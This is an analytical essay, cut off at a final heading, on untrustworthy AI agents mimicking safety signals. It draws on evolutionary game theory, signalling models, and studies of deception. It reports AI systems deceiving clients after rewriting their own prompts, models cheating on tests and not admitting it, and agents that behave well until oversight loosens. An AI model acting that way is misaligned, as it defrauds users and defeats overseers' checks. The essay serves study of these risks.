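# Mimicry of trustworthiness signals by untrustworthy AI agents

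## Why trust might reward safe AI agents, and how copying threatens that

An AI agent is a model with instructions, tools and memory that acts for someone else or for itself. Agents write software, book travel and buy services, which involves dealing with other agents, many of them unfamiliar. If people and agents prefer trustworthy partners, trust may reward safe agents and help them spread. It may equally reward agents that only look safe. Mimicry of trustworthiness signals occurs when agents that would betray their partners copy the signs that others use to recognise trustworthy agents.

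Suppose a woman asks her agent to find someone to prepare her tax return. It finds two other agents offering the service at the same price, and whichever it picks will need her bank records. Both listings contain the words "safety-trained" and name the same well-known model, and both agents reply courteously. Nothing her agent has seen distinguishes them, but one will delete the records after doing the work, and the other will sell them if a buyer turns up and nobody is likely to trace the leak.

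Safe and defecting agents do differ in disposition, meaning how an agent tends to act across situations, including unobserved ones. A safe agent is disposed to keep its commitments and avoid harm even when defecting would benefit it and go unseen. A defecting agent betrays its partner's trust when doing so benefits it, and may behave impeccably the rest of the time. A signal is anything observable that others use to judge an agent's disposition, and a mimic is a defecting agent that displays the signals of a safe one. An agent can be a mimic without its model trying to deceive anyone; for example, the person who runs the agent may have written "safety-trained" in its listing.

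Knowing the name of an agent's underlying model gives a customer only limited assurance about how the agent will behave. A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who downloads such a model can train it further on examples that weaken or undo the developer's safety training, then offer the result under the old name and description. A customer who uses the agent over the internet sees its replies but not its weights, and the name doesn't show whether the weights have changed. The operator may not need to retrain the model at all, since new instructions or a new tool can turn an unaltered model into a badly behaved agent.

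### The argument from trust

The hope that trust will favour safe agents rests on four premises:

1. Users and agents choose whom they deal with.
2. They prefer safe partners.
3. They can tell which agents are safe.
4. The business an agent wins by being safe is worth more than the gains it gives up by being safe.

If all of these conditions hold, safe agents get more work, their operators run more copies of them, and rival developers imitate them. This doesn't require anyone to care about AI safety in general, because whoever chooses an agent only has to look after their own interests.

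Older industries offer some evidence for the preference for safe partners. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) points to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers put safety first. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This pressure may be somewhat weaker for AI agents, since a plane crash is public and the sale of someone's bank records might never come to light.

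People may also want an agent that is safe for themselves without wanting one that is safe for everybody. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagined less responsible companies replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Such a company wants an agent that is loyal to it and is content for others to bear the harm. So the premise that people prefer safe agents is fairly secure for honesty towards whoever chooses the agent, but much weaker for avoiding harm to third parties.

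Hendrycks's example also shows a disadvantage of being safe. An agent willing to break a rule has every option that a scrupulous agent has, and a few more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when it can use them without being caught. A safe agent has to attract enough business to make up for that advantage.

Mimicry undermines the assumption that users can tell which agents are safe. If users had no choice of partner, or did not care about safety, safety would go unrewarded. If they can choose and do care, but cannot tell which agents are safe, their demand for safety benefits mimics, which win as much business as safe agents and also keep the gains from defecting. How far mimics spread depends on how common they already are, how many resources copying takes, and how often someone catches them.

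The biological counterpart is aggressive mimicry, in which a predator or parasite copies an organism that its victim finds attractive or harmless. In the better-known Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal looks dangerous, as a hoverfly resembles a wasp. On coral reefs, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse removes parasites from other fish. *Who Resembles Whom?* describes the false cleanerfish as matching the wrasse very precisely in size, shape and colour, but it bites pieces out of other fishes' fins. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* recounts early fieldwork in Okinawa which found it feeding mainly on the tentacles of tubeworms. Similarly, a defecting agent may do honest work most of the time.

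### Would selection favour the deceivers?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was pessimistic about where competition between AIs would lead. He was writing in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and mostly about future systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. AI development meets all three because there are many AIs, developers build new versions from old ones, and people copy some far more than others.

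Hendrycks observed that being useful to its user helps an AI spread, but so does only appearing useful. When people reward a model for answers they believe are right, they also reward it for agreeing with their mistakes. He expected something similar with concealed selfishness. In a large population of AIs, perhaps only a few could hide selfish tendencies at first. People would be less likely to shut those few down because they would not look dangerous, so the trait would become more common.

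Behavioural tests would not necessarily stop this. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, and the cars polluted more on the road. Hendrycks also drew on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who noted that human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either. Predatory people restrain themselves when punishment is likely but still pass on their inclinations, so punishment favours people who hide such inclinations at least as much as people who lack them.

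Hendrycks thought that reciprocity would protect humans only for as long as they have something to offer. In direct reciprocity, one party helps another because it expects the favour back, which requires that the two meet again. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, with others helping those they know to be helpful. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and AIs far more capable than any human might likewise find us of little use while continuing to trade favours among themselves. In lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) said without qualification that advanced AI would see no upside in reciprocating with humans.

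This worry is different from mimicry. Even a perfectly accurate reputation could fail to influence an agent that needs nothing from the people who know about it. The argument concerns whether an AI gains anything by winning human business, and agents whose operators depend on paying customers plainly do. His argument about deception, unlike this one, already applies to such agents.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen said he did not understand why Hendrycks saw so much force in this reasoning, and asked for an actual model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. The request was fair, because verbal argument alone cannot settle whether concealed defection spreads faster than people can find and remove it.

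The most developed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies those conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because people kill, or refuse to breed from, dogs that attack humans. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, and so far it has not been blind for AI. Humans decide which systems to develop and release, and they can be expected to weed out any that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. It would end if AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. The AIs would then have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be gravely dangerous.

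They also consider the objection that an AI which understands how people select it could hide its real motives. They concede that a selfish AI with that understanding would try to subvert its own domestication. But it would already have to be selfish, so the objection comes close to assuming its conclusion. And for natural selection to be the cause, the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. They say they have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

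This seems right as an answer to Hendrycks on the origins of selfishness. It is a much weaker answer to mimicry, because a fraudster can make the first defecting agent by altering an open-weight model. That agent would be domesticated in the philosophers' sense, since a human controls its copying. But a domesticated agent is not necessarily safe, as they point out, since some people breed dogs to be vicious.

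The analogy has a further weakness, which Darwin identified in a passage that Boudry and Friederich themselves quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders can remove biting because dogs bite in front of people, but they cannot select against a disposition that shows itself only when nobody is looking.

In another reply, a reader commenting on an online summary of Hendrycks's paper distinguished two senses of altruism. An act can be altruistic in that it lowers the actor's own chances of propagating, or in that it comes from real concern for someone else. Parents' care for their children is altruistic only in the second sense, because their concern is real but also spreads their genes. People are probably more likely to keep and copy AIs that behave as though they care about human welfare, and if so, caring helps an AI propagate.

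Selfish AIs could pretend to care. The reader answered that pretending would make them only as successful as sincere AIs, so there was no reason to expect them to take over. But a pretender could do better than a sincere AI, because it can behave well or cheat, whichever benefits it more at the time. The reader conceded that this objection had some merit. The reader also argued that people might weed out selfish AIs before they acquire the patience, understanding of their situation and skill at deception that pretending requires. This would not help against a mimic whose human operator supplies the patience and skill at deception.

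The reader's boldest suggestion was that AIs might read one another's source code, recognise fellow altruists with high accuracy, and form groups that exclude pretenders and outcompete them. In nature, a selfish individual can join a group of altruists by faking altruism, or can be born into the group with a chance mutation that makes it selfish. Reading code would make faking harder, and AIs that want their successors to share their goals would guard against such mutations. But if an AI's weights are open, an outsider can deliberately change them to make it selfish. It is also unclear whether one agent can read another's disposition from its program or weights.

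### Trust as type detection

Each of these replies works only if people or agents can see what they are selecting. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory of trust around the difficulty of seeing this in "Trust in Signs" (2001). They set it in a simple game, for which Beckert's *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (2005) gives illustrative payoffs. If the truster refuses to deal, both sides get 0. If she deals, the other party can honour her trust, which gives each of them 1, or exploit it, which gives her −1 and him 2.

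Anyone who cares only about those payoffs will exploit her, so trusting makes sense only if she may be facing someone of another type, whose honesty or good nature makes him keep the bargain. If *p* is the probability that he is of this honest type, trusting him is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to her on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. The woman with the tax return has one safe agent and one mimic to choose from. If her agent knew only that, *p* would be exactly one half, and with these payoffs she would do no better on average by trusting the chosen agent than by doing her taxes herself.

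Beckert focuses on the party seeking trust, who gains from being trusted whether he honours that trust (a payoff of 1) or betrays it (a payoff of 2). Honest and dishonest parties therefore both have a motive to appear trustworthy, and they start working on their appearance before the truster decides whether to trust them.

On Bacharach and Gambetta's account, trusting well means detecting what type of person one is dealing with. They call the hidden qualities that would justify trust *krypta*, and the signs a truster can observe, such as clothing, manner of speaking or a company logo, *manifesta*. In the introduction to *Trust in Society*, the volume that contains their essay, Cook sets out two problems this creates for the truster. The primary problem is whether she can trust this person to do this particular thing, and the secondary problem is whether she can trust the signs that he is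 trustworthy. For an AI agent, the hidden quality is its disposition, and the observable signs include its listing, manners, test results and customer ratings. A mimic exploits the secondary problem by supplying the signs without changing its disposition.

Their answer to the secondary problem comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s to explain how employers pick good workers. A diploma helps an employer identify good workers only if they can earn it more easily than bad ones. In general, a sign is secure against mimicry when sending it is worthwhile for those who have the quality but not for those who merely want to seem to have it. The signal then separates the two types. If both send it, they pool, and the observer learns nothing from it. A costly signal stays honest because it is a greater burden for a mimic than for a safe agent, relative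 to what each gains. The operator of either type of agent can add the words "safety-trained" with a few keystrokes, so the two types pool.

Beckert doubts that signs track hidden qualities as closely as the theory needs. New kinds of signal appear faster than people can learn to interpret them, and those who want to be trusted know that signals matter and invest in them accordingly. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest party may be able to spend more on signs of trustworthiness than an honest one, in which case both send the same signals even though the signals are expensive. Beckert concludes that trust acts as a "tranquilizer", which lets people go ahead despite uncertainty they cannot remove. That may be too gloomy as a general view of trust, but Dasgupta's point applies directly to AI agents. An operator who expects to sell thousands of bank records can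 outspend an honest tax preparer on badges and certificates, so an expensive signal is evidence of honesty only if it costs the mimic more, relative to the expected gain, than it costs the honest operator.

Widespread mimicry is still not inevitable, because trusters can decide how hard to look for it. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a game-theoretic model in which the extent of mimicry depends on how much effort targets put into detection, and that effort depends on how much mimicry there is. At equilibrium, the rate of mimicry is determined by how much the targets care about catching mimics, not by the mimics' own preferences. If detection is at least moderately accurate, mimicry can stay quite low even when the stakes are as high as genocide. This is only partly encouraging for the woman's agent, because checking harder helps only if a safe agent can show some sign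 that a mimic cannot easily copy.

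## When copying a signal pays: a model of selection among safe agents and mimics

A sign of safety can be useful even if some mimics copy it. How much copying it can withstand depends on what safe and defecting agents earn once someone trusts them. The following small example illustrates this with invented numbers.

### One signal, two types of agent

Suppose that users hire agents for one job at a time, as the woman with the tax return does.

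| What the user does | Agent earns | User gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a safe agent | 3 | 4 |
| Trusts a defecting agent | 5 | −6 |
| Trusts nobody | 0 | 0 |

A defecting agent earns 2 more than a safe one because it sells the customer's records as well as collecting the fee. If *p* is the probability that an agent is safe, trusting it is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6 to the user on average, so she should trust it only if *p* is at least 0.6.

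Now add a signal, such as a certificate. Let *h* be the share of all agents that are safe, *s* the fraction of safe agents that show the signal, and *m* the fraction of defecting agents that show it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the user's belief about an agent that shows the signal:

P(safe | signal) = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*m*)

Suppose 95% of safe agents show the signal, and the rest have failed a test or let a certificate lapse. If half of all agents are safe and 30% of defecting agents copy the signal, the formula gives a 0.76 probability that an agent showing it is safe, and the user should trust that agent. If defecting agents copy the signal as often as safe agents show it, the probability is 0.5, the same as before she saw the signal, and she should not trust the agent.

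Whether safe agents spread is a separate question. Assume that operators run more copies of whichever type earns more, and that users trust every agent with the signal and no agent without it. A safe agent then earns an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and a defecting agent earns 5*m*. Safe agents earn more only when *m* is below 0.57, so they can gain ground even if just over half of defecting agents copy the signal. Above 0.57, mimics gain ground until users' belief falls below 0.6 and the signal stops winning business for anyone.

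Trusting a signal can be the right choice for each user even while mimics spread. Suppose that 90% of agents are safe and that 80% of defecting agents copy the signal. A user who sees the signal should be 91% confident that the agent is safe, so she is right to trust it. But mimics earn 4 on average and safe agents 2.85, so the mimics multiply. Trusting the signal remains sensible for each user until the share of safe agents has dropped to about 56%. Users who protect only themselves can therefore help mimics spread, and they may see no cause for alarm in their own experience until late.

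Signals also cost something to produce. Write *a* for what a trusted safe agent earns and *b* for what a trusted defecting agent earns, and let *c* and *C* be what each spends on trying to show the signal. Safe agents do better when

*sa* − *c* > *mb* − *C*

Charging both types the same fee doesn't change the difference between their payoffs. If mimics copy the signal perfectly, so that *m* and *s* are both 0.95, a defecting agent gains 1.9 more than a safe one. To offset this advantage, the signal must reduce the defecting agent's payoff by at least 1.9 more than it reduces the safe agent's.

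### Paying to look behind the signal

Suppose instead that every agent, safe or not, shows the signal, so it carries no information. A user can pay 0.5 to inspect an agent and learn for certain whether it is safe. (Real inspections are sometimes wrong, which changes the numbers.) Let *x* be the share of mimics. Trusting without inspecting is worth 4 − 10*x* on average. Inspecting first, and hiring only a safe agent, is worth 4(1 − *x*) − 0.5 on average. The second is larger when 6*x* exceeds 0.5, so inspecting is better than trusting without inspection only when mimics make up more than one twelfth of the market, or about 8.3%.

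A safe agent always gets the job and earns 3. If users inspect a fraction *q* of the time, a mimic earns 5(1 − *q*) on average, which equals 3 when *q* is 0.4. When 8.3% of agents are mimics and users inspect 40% of the time, neither users nor agents gain by changing their behavior. If mimics were rarer, users would stop inspecting, and mimics would earn 5 and multiply. If mimics were more common, users would inspect every time and mimics would earn nothing.

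Inspection therefore keeps the number of mimics down but never eliminates them, because users have no reason to inspect once mimics are gone. In this example, the mimic share at equilibrium is the cost of an inspection divided by 6. Cutting that cost from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the share from 8.3% to 1.7%, and raising it to 1.5 raises the share to 25%. Above a cost of 2.4, inspection is never worthwhile, because when mimics are common enough to justify it, users do better to hire nobody. Even at a cost of 0.5, a market cannot recover if more than seven eighths of its agents are mimics at the start, because an inspection costs more than a user can expect to gain from the few safe agents she would find.

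The share of mimics depends only on the users' gains and costs, as in the game described in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*. If stolen records sold for more, so that a trusted defecting agent earned 10, users would have to inspect 70% of the time for mimics and safe agents to earn the same, but the share of mimics would still be 8.3%. A fine of 5 on each mimic that a user catches also leaves the share unchanged, because users halve their inspection rate to 20%. But if mimics are fined whether or not their users inspected, and the fine averages more than 2 per betrayal, defecting earns less than being safe and mimics disappear.

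### Frank's blush

The economist Robert Frank had used a different argument to derive a lasting mixture of honest and dishonest types. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. He observed that a blush may give away a lie, but that being known as someone who blushes is an advantage where trust matters.

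The advantage arises because people often need to commit themselves in advance. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's model, begins with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to free his hostage, who promises not to go to the police, but both know that the hostage will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the hostage could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, giving the kidnapper a secret to hold over him. In Frank's account, a conscience serves the same purpose by making it painful to break the promise, provided that other people can tell it is there.

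In the model, each person is honest or dishonest by nature, and people pair up for a single venture. In 鵜野's calculations, two honest partners earn 3 each and two dishonest partners earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the dishonest partner earns 4 and the honest one 1. Anybody can instead choose a limited venture, in which the partners can watch each other and each earns 2. Everyone also gives off a signal that depends partly on their type and partly on chance. Dishonest people score between 0 and 4 on it and honest people between 1 and 5, with most scores near the middle of each range. Only honest people score above 4, and only dishonest people score below 1. For scores in between, people use the Bayes formula above to work out the chance that a partner is honest, and honest people enter the full venture if that chance is at least one half.

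When honest people are very rare, they can safely trust only those who score above 4, and about 14% of honest people do. These pair up and earn 3 each, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people average about 2.14 to the dishonest people's 2, so honesty spreads. When nearly everyone is honest, almost any score above 1 is enough to be trusted. About 86% of dishonest people score that high, and they earn 4 by exploiting an honest partner. Dishonest people then average about 3.7 and honest people 3, so dishonesty spreads. The population therefore ends up with a mix of honest and dishonest people.

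This result holds even if inspection takes no effort. Honest people lower the score they require as the population becomes more honest, and dishonest people can then meet it. If checking also takes effort, dishonest people get through more easily. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching summary of Frank's argument, concludes that the harder it is to detect character, the more defectors a society will have, which agrees with the inspection example.

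Frank's argument depends heavily on the blush being involuntary. He points out that saying "I have a conscience, so trust me" would not be enough, and that the useful signs are those that accompany an emotion whether or not the person wants to show them. If dishonest people could reproduce the whole range of honest scores, honest people could not find each other and would lose their advantage even when rare. An operator who can rewrite what an agent displays comes much closer to this than a person trying to control their face.

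### Secret handshakes and the price of deceiving

Safe agents might be able to recognise one another by a sign of their own. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, the economist Arthur Robson (1990) considered a population stuck with a poor convention, where everyone would be better off if all switched but anyone who switches alone loses. He then introduced a mutant with a signal that does not itself lower fitness. The mutant follows the old convention with anyone who lacks the signal and the better one with anyone who shows it. It does as well as the majority when it meets them and better when it meets another mutant, so it spreads. Robson called this the secret handshake.

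The handshake works well in coordination problems. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, Robson found that the handshake could raise cooperation only temporarily. Once enough agents cooperate with anyone who gives the handshake, an agent that gives it and then defects gets a higher payoff than they do. If the same partners meet repeatedly, he thought cooperation would win in the end. Altruistic AIs that recognised each other from their source code would be using such a handshake, which would last only if nobody could copy the recognisable part without also copying the altruism.

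Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the copier's ability evolve too. Earlier models had mostly fixed how well individuals could read each other's preferences. In theirs, each individual has both preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. The model assumes that a successful deceiver knows exactly what the other wants and can make them believe anything about what the deceiver will do next. If the attempt fails, or if both are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences accurately.

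Their first main result is that, in almost all games, a population is stable only if everyone plays in the way that maximizes the combined payoff. The proof is a version of the handshake. If a type played badly against itself, a mutant could imitate that type against everyone else, play well with other mutants, and take over.

The second result concerns when such cooperation survives deceivers. Let *g* be the most anyone could gain by deviating while everyone else cooperates. Let *k* be the cost of some level of sophistication and *q* the probability that a deceiver at that level fools an unsophisticated opponent. A rare deceiver always loses *k* and gains *g* with probability *q*, so it benefits on average when *qg* is greater than *k*. The effective cost of deception is the lowest value of *k*/*q* across all levels. Heller and Mohlin showed that, if players have some way to punish a partner,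 cooperation is stable exactly when *g* is no greater than this effective cost.

In the running example, betraying a customer adds 2 to a trusted agent's earnings. A method of deception that costs 0.5 and works one time in ten has an effective cost of 5 per success, so it is not worth using. If it improves until it works half the time, its effective cost falls to 1, and honest dealing is no longer stable. Raising a method's success rate can therefore have the same effect as lowering its cost. This matters for software because one party can develop a method and many others can reuse it for almost nothing.

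In the model's stable states nobody invests in deception, which seems more reassuring than Frank's permanent mixture. The difference comes from an assumption, which Heller and Mohlin stress, that equally sophisticated individuals see each other's preferences perfectly. Two unfamiliar tax agents would see each other's preferences far less clearly.

*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models competition among conditional cooperators, open defectors and mimics (deceitful defectors). Conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone they take to be cooperative, and they spot open defectors some of the time. Deceitful defectors give up some payoff for a disguise that always works. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, they beat cooperators whenever the disguise reduces their payoff by less than defecting adds to it. This is the earlier selection inequality, applied to a signal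 that both types always show.

Open defectors, in turn, beat deceitful ones because they lose no payoff to maintaining a disguise. When Szolnoki and Perc placed the three types on a grid, where each interacted only with its neighbours, the types could replace one another in a cycle. With a moderate temptation to defect and a deduction of 0.2 from the payoff for disguise, better detection of open defectors barely changed the number of cooperators over some of the range, because deceitful defectors took the place of open ones. With perfect detection of open defectors, increasing the deduction at first even raised the number of deceitful defectors, because it did more harm to the open defectors that were displacing them. When the deduction was large enough, the deceitful defectors died out. A test that screens out clumsy fraudsters may therefore do little for honest agents if other fraudsters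 can still sustain a disguise.

### Signals that wear out

These models mostly follow one signal at a time, but in a real market, operators can invent new badges when old ones stop working. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a population with 100 possible signals that had no built-in meaning. Each signal reduced its sender's payoff by its own fixed amount, between 0 and 0.5. Each of 1,800 agents inherited a tendency to show certain signals and a rule specifying, for each signal, whether to cooperate with a partner who showed it. Agents paired up once per generation, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring, with occasional mutations.

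In the prisoner's dilemma version, two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who exploited a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. Cooperation survived, but defection was more common, and in the most frequent type of encounter one partner cooperated and the other defected. A signal spread while it attracted cooperation. Once it was popular, it also attracted exploiters, so the benefit of showing it fell and other signals replaced it. How common a signal became depended more on its net benefit than on the payoff deducted for showing it.

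The outcome was very different in the stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating and the only danger is cooperating alone. Cooperation became almost universal, and the population settled on a few signals that were easy to send. Exploiting a cooperator earned a lower payoff than cooperating, so agents had little reason to abuse a signal that worked.

Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results with equations that track only population averages. For the prisoner's dilemma, the equations predicted that cooperation would collapse. Cooperation survived when the researchers added a bonus for rare signals, to represent the period when a new signal attracts cooperation and defectors have not yet gathered around it. They added the bonus by hand and chose its size for each game, so the result shows that temporary protection from defectors is enough to explain the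 cooperation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

Although the paper calls these signals costly, a given signal costs every agent the same. The cost therefore cannot separate safe agents from mimics, and a signal is informative only until mimics copy it. Badges such as "safety-trained" seem to work the same way. If so, a new badge might help identify safe agents for a time, but that period could be short. Exploiters in the simulation had to wait for mutation and inheritance, whereas the operator of a defecting agent can copy a rival's listing within hours.

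### Trust as less frequent checking

The inspection example treated every job as separate, but a customer who keeps returning to the same agent can check everything at first and check less later. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as this reduction in monitoring, which anyone can measure without looking inside the agent.

They compared five strategies in games lasting about 50 rounds. One always cooperates and another always defects. The third, tit-for-tat, copies the partner's previous move, so it has to check that move every round, which lowers its payoff. The fourth, trust-based cooperation, checks every round until its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, then cooperates by default and checks only a quarter of the time. The fifth exploits the fourth by cooperating until it is trusted and then defecting. With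 those settings, it can defect for about four rounds on average, including the round in which its partner checks.

When Perret and colleagues added both trust-based strategies to the other three, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose at every monitoring cost they tried, even though one of the two strategies exploits trust. Trust-based cooperators were the most common type at intermediate costs because they checked their partners less often than tit-for-tat did. At high costs, unconditional defectors were the most common. Trust also helped when agents sometimes defected by accident, because a partner who isn't checking misses an isolated mistake that would make tit-for-tat retaliate.

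Cutting the checks on trusted partners from 25% of rounds to 4% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in games where defecting was less tempting. At 4%, the exploiter would betray its partner in about 21 rounds of a 50-round relationship. The exploiter knew the trust threshold, and customers could not learn to be less predictable because the model fixed both the threshold and the checking rate. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears aligned in training and pursues other goals once oversight loosens.

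*Trust or Check?*, by some of the same researchers (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), presents a related model that includes punishment. Users decide whether to adopt a developer's AI and how often to check it, and developers decide whether to make it safe, which costs them extra. An unsafe developer incurs a penalty in every round in which a user adopts its product, even if the user never checks, so the model assumes that some authority finds out the product is unsafe.

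Mathematical analysis gave three simple outcomes that can be stable. If unsafe AI harms its users on balance, the market can end up with unsafe products that nobody adopts. If unsafe AI benefits its users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, everyone may adopt unsafe products. Safe products that everyone adopts without checking are stable only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The same condition applies in the running example, where a fine imposed on mimics whether or not they are inspected must exceed 2, the amount an agent gives up by being safe.

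Cheap monitoring could partly make up for a weak penalty. In one set of simulations, safety cost 0.5, the penalty was only 0.1, and adoption brought a developer 4 in each of ten rounds. When checks cost little, all developers became safe, because an unsafe developer that met a vigilant user earned the adoption payoff only in the first round. When each check cost 0.5, the population cycled, with users checking less once products were safe and developers then exploiting them. When each check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Simulated users and developers that learned from their own experience instead of copying successful neighbours kept cooperating at somewhat higher monitoring costs, mainly because they never fully stopped experimenting, so some cautious users always remained.

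According to the paper, safe and widely used AI needs both meaningful penalties and affordable monitoring. Its results apply better to regular users than to one-off customers, because a vigilant user's main recourse is to withdraw future business. A woman who needs one tax return a year has little business to withdraw, and withdrawing it won't help if she never learns who sold her records.

Agents can do some of the checking for users. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents that could be deceivers, truth-tellers or investigators, who are honest and give up some payoff to verify what others tell them. When deceiving reduced an agent's payoff by an intermediate amount, the three types rose and fell in a cycle. Deceivers exploited truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers then did better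 than investigators because they gave up no payoff to verify.

The researchers then added AI agents that never changed their behaviour. Permanently honest agents increased deception among the rest, because deceivers never ran out of victims. On a grid, when 13% of the population was permanently honest, about 85% of the remaining agents became deceivers. Permanent investigators had the opposite effect. When they made up 29% of the population, about 66% of the others became truth-tellers. Adding still more of either kind weakened the effect. These figures probably overstate the danger of adding safe agents to a market, because in this game one side's gain is always the other's loss and two truth-tellers gain nothing from meeting. In the running example, a safe agent and its customer both profit. But the mechanism carries over, because users in a market full of safe agents also see little reason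 to inspect.

### Agents that rewrite their own sales pitch

All of these results come from mathematics or from simple simulated strategies. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's job. Each agent had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines, and the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played the client and, in a separate role, compared the bidders' statements with their profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, with no change to its weights.

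All six models tested won more often after the rewrite and lied in a larger share of their turns. When the instructions permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% of contests, and the share of its turns that contained a deception rose from 70% to 82%. When the instructions didn't mention deception, OpenAI's GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%. The number of separate false claims changed less. For Qwen it fell from 3.88 per session to 3.82, although the paper's text describes it as rising.

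Whether lying caused the wins is less clear. Agents told to reflect with honesty in mind also improved greatly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest after doing so. But these agents still deceived in around 40% of their turns, and the auditor counted more false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi than when those two models reflected without guidance. Ying and colleagues put more weight on a transfer test in nine new scenarios. Strategies developed with deception in mind won all of them for Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. Agents that had not revised their instructions won only 11% to 22%, so most of the improvement came with either kind of guidance.

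The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. The experiment doesn't test that, because it has a single round of revision and no population in which successful strategies multiply. It does show that current methods of self-improvement can make a model lie more often without anyone asking it to, and that many of these models lied often before they revised anything. Even with no permission to deceive, every model told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its sessions.

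As in a market, the client in the contest chooses between rivals based on what they say, but it lacks the protections that clients have in the models above. It cannot inspect a bidder, never finds out how the job went, and has no past dealings to go on. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena may miss the effects of long-term reputation. In the running example, this amounts to fixing the inspection rate at zero, so a mimic earns 5 to a safe agent's 3 and deception should win. The bidders also lied mostly about things like skills and deadlines, and a real client would often discover such lies within weeks. The arena is a better guide to harms that customers can't trace, such as the sale of their bank records.

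## Claims of safety training, polite behaviour and passed tests

A statement is the easiest sign of safety to produce. When the woman's agent looks for another agent to prepare her tax return, it first reads a description of each candidate that the candidate's own operator wrote. It can then talk to the candidates and may be able to find out how they did on tests. The operator of a mimic has reason to fake all of these signs, though some are much easier to copy than others.

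### What an agent's description contains

Agents increasingly find one another through standard formats. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an agent card that lists its skills. In Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a program offers tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs and outputs. These formats describe how to make a request. Mittal (2026) compared the two in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* and found that neither has a field for how often an agent is right, when it performs worse, what evidence supports its claims, or when that evidence goes out of date. Neither has a field for trust, so an operator who wants to advertise safety training has to put it in the free text, where the protocol doesn't check it.

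The developer of an agent's underlying model may publish a longer description of it, called a model card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists the kinds of data used in the later stages of training, including examples of instructions and human preferences, and states that Google filtered its data for safety and quality. A customer can't tell from this account of the training what an agent built on the model will do with her bank records.

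A claim of safety training describes the past, so it remains true even if the model later changes. If a fraudster retrains an open-weight model to weaken its safety training, the model's card doesn't change, and the fraudster can copy "this model received safety training" into an agent's listing without literally lying. An operator can also start with an honest agent and later put a different model behind the same listing. Mittal calls it drift when an agent's reliability changes but its advertisement doesn't, and notes that nothing in the current protocols would reveal the switch.

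Asking the agent directly helps little. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agent may also be honestly mistaken about itself, since language models judge their own competence poorly.

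### The market for lemons

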